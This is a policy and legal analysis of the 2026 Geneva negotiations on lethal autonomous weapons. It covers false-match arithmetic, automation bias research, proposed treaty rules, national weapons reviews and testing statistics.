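*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first deadly attack of this kind. In 2024 a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. People had chosen the area, and AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker said. Whether choosing an area amounts to control depends on who else may be inside it and how often the software is wrong.

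Suppose an area contains 25 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1% of them for tanks. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others. A weapon that searches four square kilometres examines 100 civilian vehicles and makes one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For one square kilometre, the average falls to 0.25 and the chance to about 22%. For the ten square kilometres that the officer in the valley set, the chance would be about 92%.

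Most matches can be wrong even with an error rate of only 1%. If the four square kilometres contain a single real tank, and the software recognises it nine times out of ten, the weapon will make on average 0.9 correct matches and one false one. An officer who had heard only that the software was "99% accurate" would badly misjudge the attack.

A longer mission has the same effect as a larger area if traffic keeps moving. If new vehicles replace the old ones every hour, a weapon that searches one square kilometre for four hours also examines about 100 vehicles, and the chance of a false match returns to 63%. If the vehicles stay parked and the software classifies each one the same way every time, the extra hours add no risk. Drafters should therefore set a single limit on exposure that combines area and duration, because an army could otherwise obey a strict limit on area and still raise the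 risk by letting the weapon circle all day.

The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the calculation. Software tends to fail in the same way under the same conditions, such as dust, low sun or an unfamiliar type of harvester. Suppose it makes no errors on 19 missions out of 20, but on the twentieth it mistakes 20% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The average error rate is still 1%. The table shows how this changes the risk, and what happens if the weapon must stop after two attacks. It assumes that no real tanks are in the area and that the weapon has enough munitions to attack every match.

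| Area and type of error | Expected false attacks, no cap | Chance of at least one | Expected false attacks, cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km², independent | 1 | 63% | 0.90 |
| 1 km², independent | 0.25 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 4 km², one bad mission in 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 1 km², one bad mission in 20 | 0.25 | 5% | 0.10 |

With correlated errors, most missions go well and a few go very badly. On a bad mission over four square kilometres, the weapon would attack about 20 civilian vehicles. Shrinking the area to one square kilometre barely changes the chance of a bad mission, but reduces the number of vehicles attacked to about five. Keeping the larger area but capping the weapon at two attacks reduces the expected harm more, by 90%. If errors were independent, the same cap would reduce it by only 10%.

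Norway and Nigeria were therefore right to want the limit on the number of engagements restored, because it is the only limit that still works when the officer is wrong about the software. The phrase "scale of operation" is too vague to secure it. The cap is less useful for a single munition with one warhead, which can strike only once anyway. It matters for swarms, guns and aircraft that carry several weapons, but only if it applies to the whole group. If an army launched fifty munitions with a cap of one each, it could still carry out fifty engagements.

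An officer cannot do any of these calculations without a realistic error rate for the conditions at hand. One delegation made this point in the September debate, saying that a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment, according to a UN transcript. Negotiators cut the requirement for predictability from the final report. Whether to ban unpredictable weapons outright is a separate choice, but a duty to exercise judgment means little if nobody has to supply the figures that judgment depends on.

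### Whether a human supervisor helps

The form of human control that many people think of first, a soldier who watches a screen and can veto an attack, has a mixed record at best.

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April a Patriot shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot.

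People were supervising in each case. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot batteries' operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that with some 60 units deployed and 41,000 coalition sorties, there were millions of occasions when a battery might observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill. False matches with farm vehicles pose the same problem.

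Psychologists call undue trust in a machine's output "automation bias". For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events, while those with a reliable but imperfect aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to report.

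In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to perform a military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Operator training therefore carries a risk, because a short briefing on AI could make operators more credulous than no briefing at all.

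*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments using images from a simulated drone. Participants saw each image briefly, decided whether it showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their answer about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second, and their accuracy fell substantially.

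None of these participants was a trained soldier with a real weapon, and a professional who expected to be held responsible for a death might well resist bad advice more often. But the Patriot crews were professionals, and they were under more time pressure than anyone in a laboratory. Together, the evidence is strong enough to reject a rule that relies on last-minute approval alone, though supervision can still be useful. If a supervisor stopped half the false matches in the four-square-kilometre example, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would fall from 63% to about 39%. Cutting the area to one square kilometre would lower it to 22%, even if the supervisor stopped none of the false matches.

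Limits set in advance also have a weakness, because the officer who chooses them may trust the software as uncritically as the one who watches the screen. But there is time to think when choosing them, and a second person can check them before launch. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. The experiments support this if that understanding includes knowing when the machine fails.

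### Is the standard too vague?

Critics of human control as a legal standard argue that nobody can say when an army has met it. Panama rejected this criticism during the September debate because delegates had been discussing the concept for more than ten years, though that does not show that the standard is clear. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine acknowledged that "control" and "judgment" are still not entirely defined. It said that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, and that states should make that choice "with our eyes open". Its delegate pointed to the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used to assess attacks.

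A standard for human control could work like the rule of proportionality. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are excessive for the destruction of one tank, yet states accept the rule, military lawyers teach it and courts can apply it. A fixed number would be worse, since it would permit needless deaths in some attacks and forbid justified ones in others.

The comparison with proportionality is fair, but it proves less than supporters need. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, whereas delegations have not agreed on whether people must control the machine, its effects or the decision to use it. Proportionality also shows that a vague standard can be law, but not that it restrains anyone. Commanders have wide discretion under it, and outsiders seldom have the information to prove a breach.

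Drafters can fix the first problem by adopting the ICRC's answer that humans must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. A proposal from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security also names who must exercise that control. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time. Military lawyers already know whom the quoted phrase covers because it comes from existing humanitarian law. Such a standard would be about as vague as the rule of proportionality.

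Solving the second problem requires firm duties under the standard. A treaty could require users to set limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks before every use, but let them choose the values. Singapore's air-defence crew could limit its system to a few seconds and a narrow arc of sky. An officer could no longer launch a munition with no time limit and claim to have exercised judgment. Proving afterwards which limits applied would require records. These duties would require more of states than the present list does, but less than its critics fear, because the treaty would not prescribe a model of supervision or any maximum values.

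Fixed figures belong only where the right value does not depend on the surroundings. Under the technical annex to the amended mines protocol, no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A similar figure could govern how reliably an autonomous weapon shuts down at the end of its set operating time. A fixed maximum search area would make less sense, because a square kilometre may contain nobody at sea but twenty thousand people in a city.

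## Choosing what to ban and what to restrict

Limits on area, time and number of attacks can make an autonomous weapon safer, but they don't settle whether there are kinds that armies should never use. Most states favor a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the rest. In a United Nations transcript, Switzerland summarizes this as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others".

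A weapon belongs in the first tier if no condition on its use would make it acceptable, and in the second if some conditions would. The Convention already makes this distinction. Its full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions", as Panama pointed out, and its amended mines protocol bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find but allows others under conditions.

Governments can agree to two tiers, however, and still ban almost nothing under the first. A useful test of each proposed rule is therefore whether an army that already obeys humanitarian law would have to change anything.

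### The five rules in the July draft

The table uses the paragraph numbers from the July 2026 draft, because delegates renumbered the paragraphs in the last two days of the talks. It summarises the rules from the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS.

| Paragraph | Rule | New law? | Position by 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Never use an autonomous weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or has no other lawful use | No | Kept, probably reworded |
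| 32 | Do not use one if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires | Partly | Probably dropped |
| 33 | Do not direct one at civilians or civilian objects | No | Probably kept |
| 34 | Do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer one that has no lawful use | Yes | Removed on 3 September |
| 35 | Use autonomous weapons only in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions | No | Kept, reworded to match the Convention's preamble |

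Paragraph 31 restates existing law. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. The rule also bans very little, because few armies would buy a weapon that they could not use lawfully anywhere. A munition that confuses tanks with delivery vans in a suburb may still have a lawful use in an empty desert, so the rule would not ban it.

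Delegates nevertheless argued about the verb in paragraph 31. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used". According to the United Nations transcript, it called this a matter of style. India sympathised. Norway admitted that the two versions create more or less the same duty, but wanted to keep "prohibited" because the word marks the first tier, and Austria, Cuba, Panama, Peru and Switzerland agreed. By the next afternoon Turkey was listing paragraph 31 among those that use "must", so Russia's change seems to have been accepted. The change makes little legal difference, but drafters of a protocol should still go back to "it is prohibited", the usual wording in the Convention's protocols, so that nobody can argue that the new wording creates a weaker duty.

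Paragraph 33, nearly a copy of a sentence in the incendiary weapons protocol, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, which are already war crimes. It would not protect the driver of the harvester on the valley road, because the officer never intended to attack a harvester. Paragraph 35 repeats the three main rules on attacks.

Repeating existing law in a new protocol has some use. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I, so their obligations under these rules are, at most, customary. A new protocol would turn them into treaty obligations for the states that accepted it. Turkey evidently anticipated this when it insisted, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that "must" creates no new duties. But a treaty that only repeated existing law would change little on the battlefield, and governments could cite it for years as proof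 that they had dealt with the matter.

Stop Killer Robots has suggested expanding the first tier by banning any system that people cannot use in accordance with the measures for human control. A munition that nobody could restrict to an area or a time would then be illegal even if it had a lawful use somewhere. For this to work, states would first have to make those measures compulsory, which they have not done.

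### Effects that nobody can anticipate

Paragraph 32 deserves the most attention of the five. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The July draft added that people must be able to anticipate those effects.

Suppose engineers have tested a munition in a desert, where it mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. An officer now wants to use it in a snow-covered suburb, where it may do just as well but nobody has tested it. Under existing law, a critic would have to argue that the officer neglected feasible precautions, or show that the munition could not tell civilian vehicles from tanks. Paragraph 32 would forbid the attack because the officer doesn't know how the munition would perform there, even if the attack would have gone well. Armies would have to find out how a weapon behaves in new surroundings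 before using it there.

The closing words, "as required by IHL", support a weaker reading. A government could argue that the law requires commanders to anticipate only what they reasonably can with the information they have, in which case the paragraph adds nothing to existing law. Drafters who want the stronger reading will have to state it explicitly.

The United States said it had technical concerns about paragraphs 32 and 33, and that both overlap with the paragraphs around them. The objection has some merit. Paragraph 31 covers a weapon that is unlawful everywhere, and paragraph 35 covers any attack that breaks the law, so paragraph 32 doesn't cover any further unlawful attacks. But an officer who doesn't know how a weapon will behave can't tell whether paragraph 35 allows the attack, and paragraph 32 prohibits launching it in that case.

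Another worry is that nobody can predict exactly what will happen in war. One delegate answered in the September debate that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a UN transcript. Gunners don't know where each shell will land, but they have tables that show how widely shells scatter at a given range. An officer could similarly know a munition's errors without knowing which vehicle it will hit.

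A treaty should not copy the phrase "cannot be anticipated and limited", because it is ambiguous. It could forbid a weapon that fails either condition, or only one that fails both. An officer might know that a munition will attack one van in five in a crowded town but have no way to prevent it. The officer can anticipate the effects but cannot limit them, so under the second reading the paragraph would allow the attack. It would be safer to forbid the use of an autonomous weapon unless those who plan or decide upon the attack can both anticipate its effects and limit them as the law requires.

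Negotiators probably dropped the rule during the talks. By the afternoon of 4 September the later paragraphs had moved up by one number, so delegates must have deleted a paragraph or merged two. The ICRC later complained that the report lacked a ban on unpredictable weapons, which suggests that this rule was the one lost. Negotiators also removed a requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, which the ICRC had paired with paragraph 32 in its August working paper. Restoring the ban should be an early aim in 2027. It is easier to defend than a ban on a whole type of weapon, because an army that has done its testing would not have to give up any weapons.

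### Weapons triggered by people

The ICRC's working paper also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any others whose target profile represents people. Neither the December nor the July draft contained this ban. The quoted words closely follow the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would be new law, since soldiers are lawful targets and no treaty requires a person to select them.

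The ICRC's main argument is that soldiers stop being lawful targets once they are wounded or surrendering, and often the only sign is a dropped rifle, a raised hand or a body that no longer moves. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violating the laws of war. It also mentions the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A weapon that cannot detect surrender could leave no survivors even if nobody ordered that.

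It also predicts that police will acquire such weapons. Human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine set to fire at anyone matching a profile would be unlikely to meet that standard. This argument is hard to address through the Convention, whose rules govern armed conflict and would not bind a police force in peacetime. A ban on developing the weapons would do more to prevent police use than a ban on using them in war, because there would be none for the police to buy.

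The third concern is that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify the weapons. The ICRC's wording is weak here because it forbids states to "develop and use" them but omits transfer. Drafters should add transfer, and change "and" to "or" so that a state that develops the weapons without using them cannot claim to be outside the ban.

Campaigners support the proposal, though some have been willing to wait for it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists it among the changes that "can wait for negotiations". In 2025, the campaign group Article 36 called the ban critical for protecting civilians but did not expect states to agree on it soon.

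The best military objection to a ban concerns defending a position against infantry. Suppose twenty soldiers hold an outpost at night, behind a fence and warning signs, and two hundred attackers run towards them across open ground. Jamming may have cut the link to a remote operator, and an automatic gun could save the defenders' lives. No civilian has any reason to be there, so the case removes the risk to civilians that makes most people uneasy about these weapons.

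Speed matters less here than against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, while a soldier running at two metres a second needs two and a half minutes to cross 300 metres. That gives a gunner in the outpost time to choose targets, at least until too many attackers arrive at once. The ICRC's concern about surrender is also most acute on the ground in front of the outpost, because a failed assault leaves wounded people crawling and others trying to give up.

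Armies have adapted to a similar rule before. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines still allows directional charges that a soldier sets off by hand, so armies could keep the charges if they gave up the tripwires. That precedent weakened in 2025, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Governments that want mines back on their borders will not readily give up a gun that, unlike a mine, can distinguish a person from an animal. A ban on weapons that target people would protect those who are wounded or surrendering better than any restriction could, but its supporters would have to persuade these five countries, among others.

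Under the ICRC's wording, a munition that hunts tanks does not count as targeting people, even though a tank usually has three or four people inside. The test is what triggers the weapon, which in this case is the shape and heat of a vehicle. The mine ban makes the same distinction by exempting mines designed to react to a vehicle "as opposed to a person", and drafters could borrow that phrase.

Small vehicles are harder to classify. Much of what a sensor detects on a moving motorcycle is the rider, and an inflatable boat carrying eight soldiers may have the same heat signature as the soldiers alone. A drafter could ask whether the weapon would still attack an empty vehicle. If it would not, people are part of the target profile and the ban should apply. This test would not protect a tank crew that climbs out with raised hands beside a vehicle the munition is about to hit. The proposed ban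 leaves that risk in place so that armies have a rule they can apply.

The ban should also allow engineers to train machines to recognise people, because a munition needs that ability to hold fire when someone walks into view.

### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC's other missing rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC's examples are missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking objects that are military objectives only because of their use or location, though people could still aim weapons at them.

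This rule belongs in the second tier because it restricts what the weapons may attack without banning any of them. The ICRC says the rule appeared in earlier drafts and cites the one from December 2025. But that draft referred only to "military objects", and the law already forbids attacks on anything else. The rule would be new only if it included the words "by nature".

The ICRC illustrates its reasoning with the example of a bus. At nine o'clock a city bus is taking forty soldiers to the front, and an enemy officer sees them through a drone's camera. The officer launches a munition with that model of bus as its target profile and a search time of two hours. At half past nine the soldiers get off. At ten the munition finds the bus, which is now full of civilians.

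The bus was a military objective at nine because soldiers were using it, but it had become a civilian object by ten. The officer did not aim at civilians, so paragraph 33 does not clearly apply. Paragraph 31 does not clearly apply either, because the munition has lawful uses. The launch might violate the rule on precautions, but the officer can reply that the soldiers were plainly there. That reply would be harder to make under paragraph 32, because nobody could anticipate who would be on the bus an hour later.

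A ban on targeting people would not protect the passengers either, because the target profile is a bus. The ban would apply only if the munition were set to react to the people inside, for example to the body heat of forty passengers.

The restriction to objects that are military by nature would stop the attack at nine o'clock, before the munition left the ground, because a city bus does not become military by nature when soldiers board it. But the officer may then have to let forty enemy soldiers through, unless someone can strike the bus at once with a weapon aimed by a person. Supporters of the restriction should admit that it forbids some otherwise lawful attacks that would have harmed no civilians.

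The restriction also prevents only one kind of mistake. If the bus were instead an armoured troop carrier that dropped off its soldiers at half past nine and picked up fleeing families, the restriction would still allow the munition to attack it, because the carrier is military by nature. The proportionality rule might prohibit the attack, but the munition cannot detect who is inside.

The restriction creates a more awkward problem when the enemy is an armed group, or a regular army that buys civilian equipment. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to it was originally a civilian product, and so was a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade. If neither is military by nature, an army could use autonomous weapons against an enemy's tanks but not its pickups. A base also could not let its guns fire automatically at small attack drones, although this is one of the most useful and least risky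 uses of such guns.

Drafters can fix much of this. They could state that a civilian object that has been physically turned into a weapon counts as military by nature under the protocol, as long as the autonomous weapon's sensors can detect the change. They could also exempt uncrewed aircraft and munitions heading for a defended position. A sniper's house or a bridge on an enemy supply route would rightly stay off limits to autonomous weapons. These exceptions would also give France, the Netherlands and Switzerland less reason to object, as all three had legal doubts about limits on targets in 2021.

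### Use, possession and development

A treaty can forbid people to use a weapon, or also to build, keep and sell it. Earlier treaties differ on this.

| Treaty | Use | Transfer | Development, production and stockpiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapons protocol, 1980 | Restricted | No rule | No rule |
| Laser protocol, 1995 | Banned | Banned | No rule |
| Amended mines protocol, 1996 | Restricted, and banned for some mines | Banned for the prohibited mines | No rule |
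| Anti-personnel mine ban, 1997 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The two treaties with the widest scope came from outside the Convention, and none of the Convention's protocols forbids a state to develop or keep a weapon. Paragraph 34 of the July draft contained a request that states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that have no lawful use, which would have gone further than any of those protocols.

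The chair removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have. Austria, Brazil, Chile, New Zealand and others regretted the removal. Germany put on record that it still considers these subjects "an integral part of the future negotiations". The choice of verb would not be a problem in a binding protocol, where "shall" would be the normal word.

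The other objections would remain. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant as an absolute ban, like those on weapons of mass destruction, or as a new standard whose limits states would still have to work out. The December version let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants in the January 2026 consultations called this a loophole. The chair explained that the wording came from the cluster munitions treaty.

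A limit on how many banned weapons a state may keep suits cluster bombs better than autonomous weapons. An army cannot fight a war with a hundred live bomblets kept to train its clearance teams. But the dangerous part of a prohibited autonomous weapon may be its software, and an army that keeps one copy can install it on ten thousand drones. Drafters could instead allow states to keep such software only on test equipment that carries no live warhead.

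Which activities a ban prohibits also matters less than which weapons it covers. Every manufacturer believes that its product has some lawful use, so a ban on making weapons that have none would close very few factories. A ban on developing weapons that target people would affect real projects, because engineers know when they are writing a target profile for a human body. For weapons in the second tier, a development ban makes no sense, since the same munition may be lawful to use over open sea but not over a town.

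Transfer is the part of paragraph 34 most likely to come back. The laser and mines protocols already cover transfers of those weapons. Armenia told the September session that it would have liked the text to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons, and India had also raised diversion.

The final report also dropped the requirement that states take the rules into account in "design, development, and use". That wording was never strong, because a company could take a rule into account and then decide against it. Without it, the duties fall mainly on soldiers, who have to work with whatever the engineers gave them. A drafter can fix this by adding design requirements to each rule. If the treaty restricts targets to objects that are military by nature, it can also require that the weapon accept only target profiles that its army has approved for that purpose. If it requires an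 officer to call off an attack when circumstances change, it can also require that the officer have a means of doing so.

Russia may have supplied a starting point. On 3 September its delegate proposed adding to paragraph 32 a passage that the group had agreed in 2019. It requires states to consider the risk of civilian casualties during the "design, development, testing and deployment" of these weapons, along with the risks of losing control of them and of terrorists acquiring them. Russia presumably preferred this to a ban because it does not oblige anyone to give up a weapon. But after proposing this, Russia would find it hard to argue in 2027 that the text should not cover design and development.

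## National reviews, testing and training

Most of the rules proposed in Geneva depend on information that only the army buying a weapon can collect. The officer on the valley road cannot anticipate a munition's effects unless someone has measured how often it mistakes a harvester for a tank. Armies can do that work before a new treaty is agreed, and most already have a legal duty to do some of it.

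### Who has to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so it covers imports. It is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war, as Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. Some governments had wanted an international mechanism to assess new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. The idea found little support, and the protocol left each state to judge its own weapons.

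The vast majority of states have joined the protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. The exceptions include the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey, all of which build armed drones. Some states outside the protocol review their weapons anyway, and the United States has done so since 1974.

The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, suggests in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* that the duty to review weapons arguably applies to every state, because a government that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. In September 2026 Turkey guarded against this argument by saying, according to the United Nations transcript, that each state would conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 of the report "in accordance with its own obligations". Turkey has no obligation under Article 36, so on its reading the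 "must" in that paragraph may not require it to do anything.

Joining the protocol does not guarantee that a state conducts reviews. SIPRI (2017) found that only "a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal procedure, and noted that Article 36 gives no concrete guidance on setting one up. Other states may review weapons without saying so. Interest has since grown, and Australia convened expert meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025 where officials could compare methods. One theme listed in a report on the earlier discussions, which the blog barnoldlaw (2024) reposted, is whether "legal review" means a process or its outcome.

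### Reviewing a weapon that learns

Lawyers who review a rifle look mainly at the wounds it causes and whether a soldier can aim it, and they can leave the choice of target to the soldier. With an autonomous munition, they must also examine how the software chooses targets. If engineers trained that software on examples, nobody can tell from the code alone how it will classify an unfamiliar vehicle, so the lawyers depend on testers.

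Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy the munition from the valley road. A thorough review would go through six steps:

1. **Intended use.** The army states where and against what it plans to use the munition, for example against tanks on rural roads, in daylight, between spring and autumn.
2. **Target profile.** Engineers specify which sensor readings trigger an attack, and the lawyers ask what else could produce them. A tracked excavator with a hot engine might.
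3. **Test conditions.** Testers reproduce the intended use, including the difficult parts, such as dust, low sun, decoys and harvesters.
4. **Error rates.** They count false matches separately from missed tanks. Engineers can often reduce false matches by making the munition more cautious, at the price of missing more tanks.
5. **Limits on use.** The lawyers turn the results into conditions, such as a maximum search time, a maximum density of civilian traffic and a ban on use in snow.
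6. **Updates.** The ministry decides in advance which changes to the software will require another review.

The last step, reviewing modifications, is the hardest. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for a review of modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. But nobody knows whether an update has a significant impact until they test it. For example, retraining a munition to recognise tanks in snow may also change how it classifies farm machinery in summer.

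A more practical rule would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update. The lawyers would start a new review if false matches rose by more than an agreed margin, or if the army changed the target profile or the intended use. Testers would have to keep the test images away from the engineers, who could otherwise train the software to pass.

Cyber weapons, like learning systems, change after approval. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on experience with them to work out when a learning system needs another review. Software that keeps learning during a mission is the extreme case, because once it changes, it is no longer the version the lawyers approved. Armies can avoid this problem by freezing the software before launch.

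### What a perfect test score shows

Suppose the munition encounters 300 civilian vehicles in independent trials and attacks none of them. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and lower when *p* is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any test without failures, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

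An error rate of 1% is still dangerous because, as in the earlier example, a munition that examines 100 civilian vehicles has a 63% chance of attacking at least one. The table shows how many error-free trials it takes to rule out such risks.

| Trials without a false match | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one false attack among 100 civilian vehicles, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
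| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Testers who want to allow for one failure and still show a rate below 1% need 473 trials. They should fix the number of trials beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes pass a weapon that fails too often.

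These figures apply only to conditions like those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Three hundred flights past the same harvester on one sunny afternoon are closer to one independent trial than to 300. The software described earlier makes no errors on 19 missions out of 20 but mistakes a fifth of civilian vehicles for tanks on the twentieth. If its failures depend on the day's weather, a team that runs all 300 trials in one day has a 95% chance of seeing a perfect score. The team would need to test on 59 days with independent conditions to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad day. A ministry should therefore ask how many days, places and vehicles the tests covered.

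### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the best-known national policy on these weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a senior review to the ordinary legal one. Top officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this when there is an urgent military need. In a letter to the defence secretary, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. The directive does not clearly define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires.

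Under the original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the military's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries had to certify that a weapon met 11 additional requirements. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 update, reported that no part of the Pentagon had tried to obtain this certification. It presented this as proof that the review process was rigorous. But developers may also have relied on the directive's exemptions, or kept an operator in the process to avoid the review.

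The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined later that year to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review. Other governments can copy the American procedure, but without knowing whether it has ever led the Pentagon to reject a weapon.

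In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered in June that the directive be revised by 3 September and that the Pentagon review it every year after that. The memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then restrict American use of their bases.

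However, the same memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders standard methods for testing it. So when American diplomats helped to strike out "predictable and reliable" in Geneva three months later, they were probably objecting more to promising reliability than to reliability itself.

The 2023 directive remains in force unless the Pentagon has issued a new version without announcing it; none had been reported by early December. Preparations to use more of these weapons are moving faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for drone warfare should reach its first stage of readiness by October 2027.

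Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process compulsory, require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and set up a register of failures and near misses. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the House version leaves much more to the Pentagon. The office that would test the weapons under realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, which could leave it without enough staff to carry out any tests the law requires.

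### British and Australian policy

The United Kingdom and Australia have joined Additional Protocol I, so their governments cannot waive the legal review. Their wording on human involvement differs from the Pentagon's. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes a British policy of November 2024 that requires "appropriate human oversight", while wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control".

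Australia has been unusually open about its reviews. It published a description of the process in 2018 and has also hosted the expert meetings. The Cove nevertheless calls Australia's position in Geneva permissive and aligned with its British and American allies.

If all three countries bought the same munition, one would assess it for "judgment", another for "oversight" and the third for "control". They might well reach the same result, but nobody could tell from their policies. A shared list of test conditions and error rates would make their results easier to compare than a shared adjective in their policies would.

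### What the expert group asks for

The December 2025 draft covers the whole life of a weapon, from study and development to later modifications. It calls for legal reviews, tests in realistic simulations of the places where weapons will operate, training for commanders and operators, and measures to reduce bias in data and counter automation bias. The draft uses "should" for most of these measures, but the wording on legal reviews changed to "must" in September.

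The draft does not specify how many tests are enough or who should run them. Simulations cost little to run, so testers can repeat them thousands of times, but every run shares the simulator's mistakes. Testers therefore also need enough live trials to check that the simulated munition fails in the same situations as the real one.

Bias often means that the training data contain too few examples of some objects or settings. A munition trained mostly on pictures of European farms may do badly with the trucks and minibuses of another region. An average error rate can hide this. If a munition makes no errors in a test of 300 vehicles but only ten are minibuses, the result shows only that it mistakes fewer than about 26% of minibuses for tanks. Testers should report results separately for each important type of vehicle and terrain.

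Officers also need to see the test results. An army could attach to each munition a one-page summary of the tested conditions, error rates and limits on use, and could show trainees recordings of the munition's failures. This would make the draft's call for training in a weapon's "capabilities and limitations" more specific.

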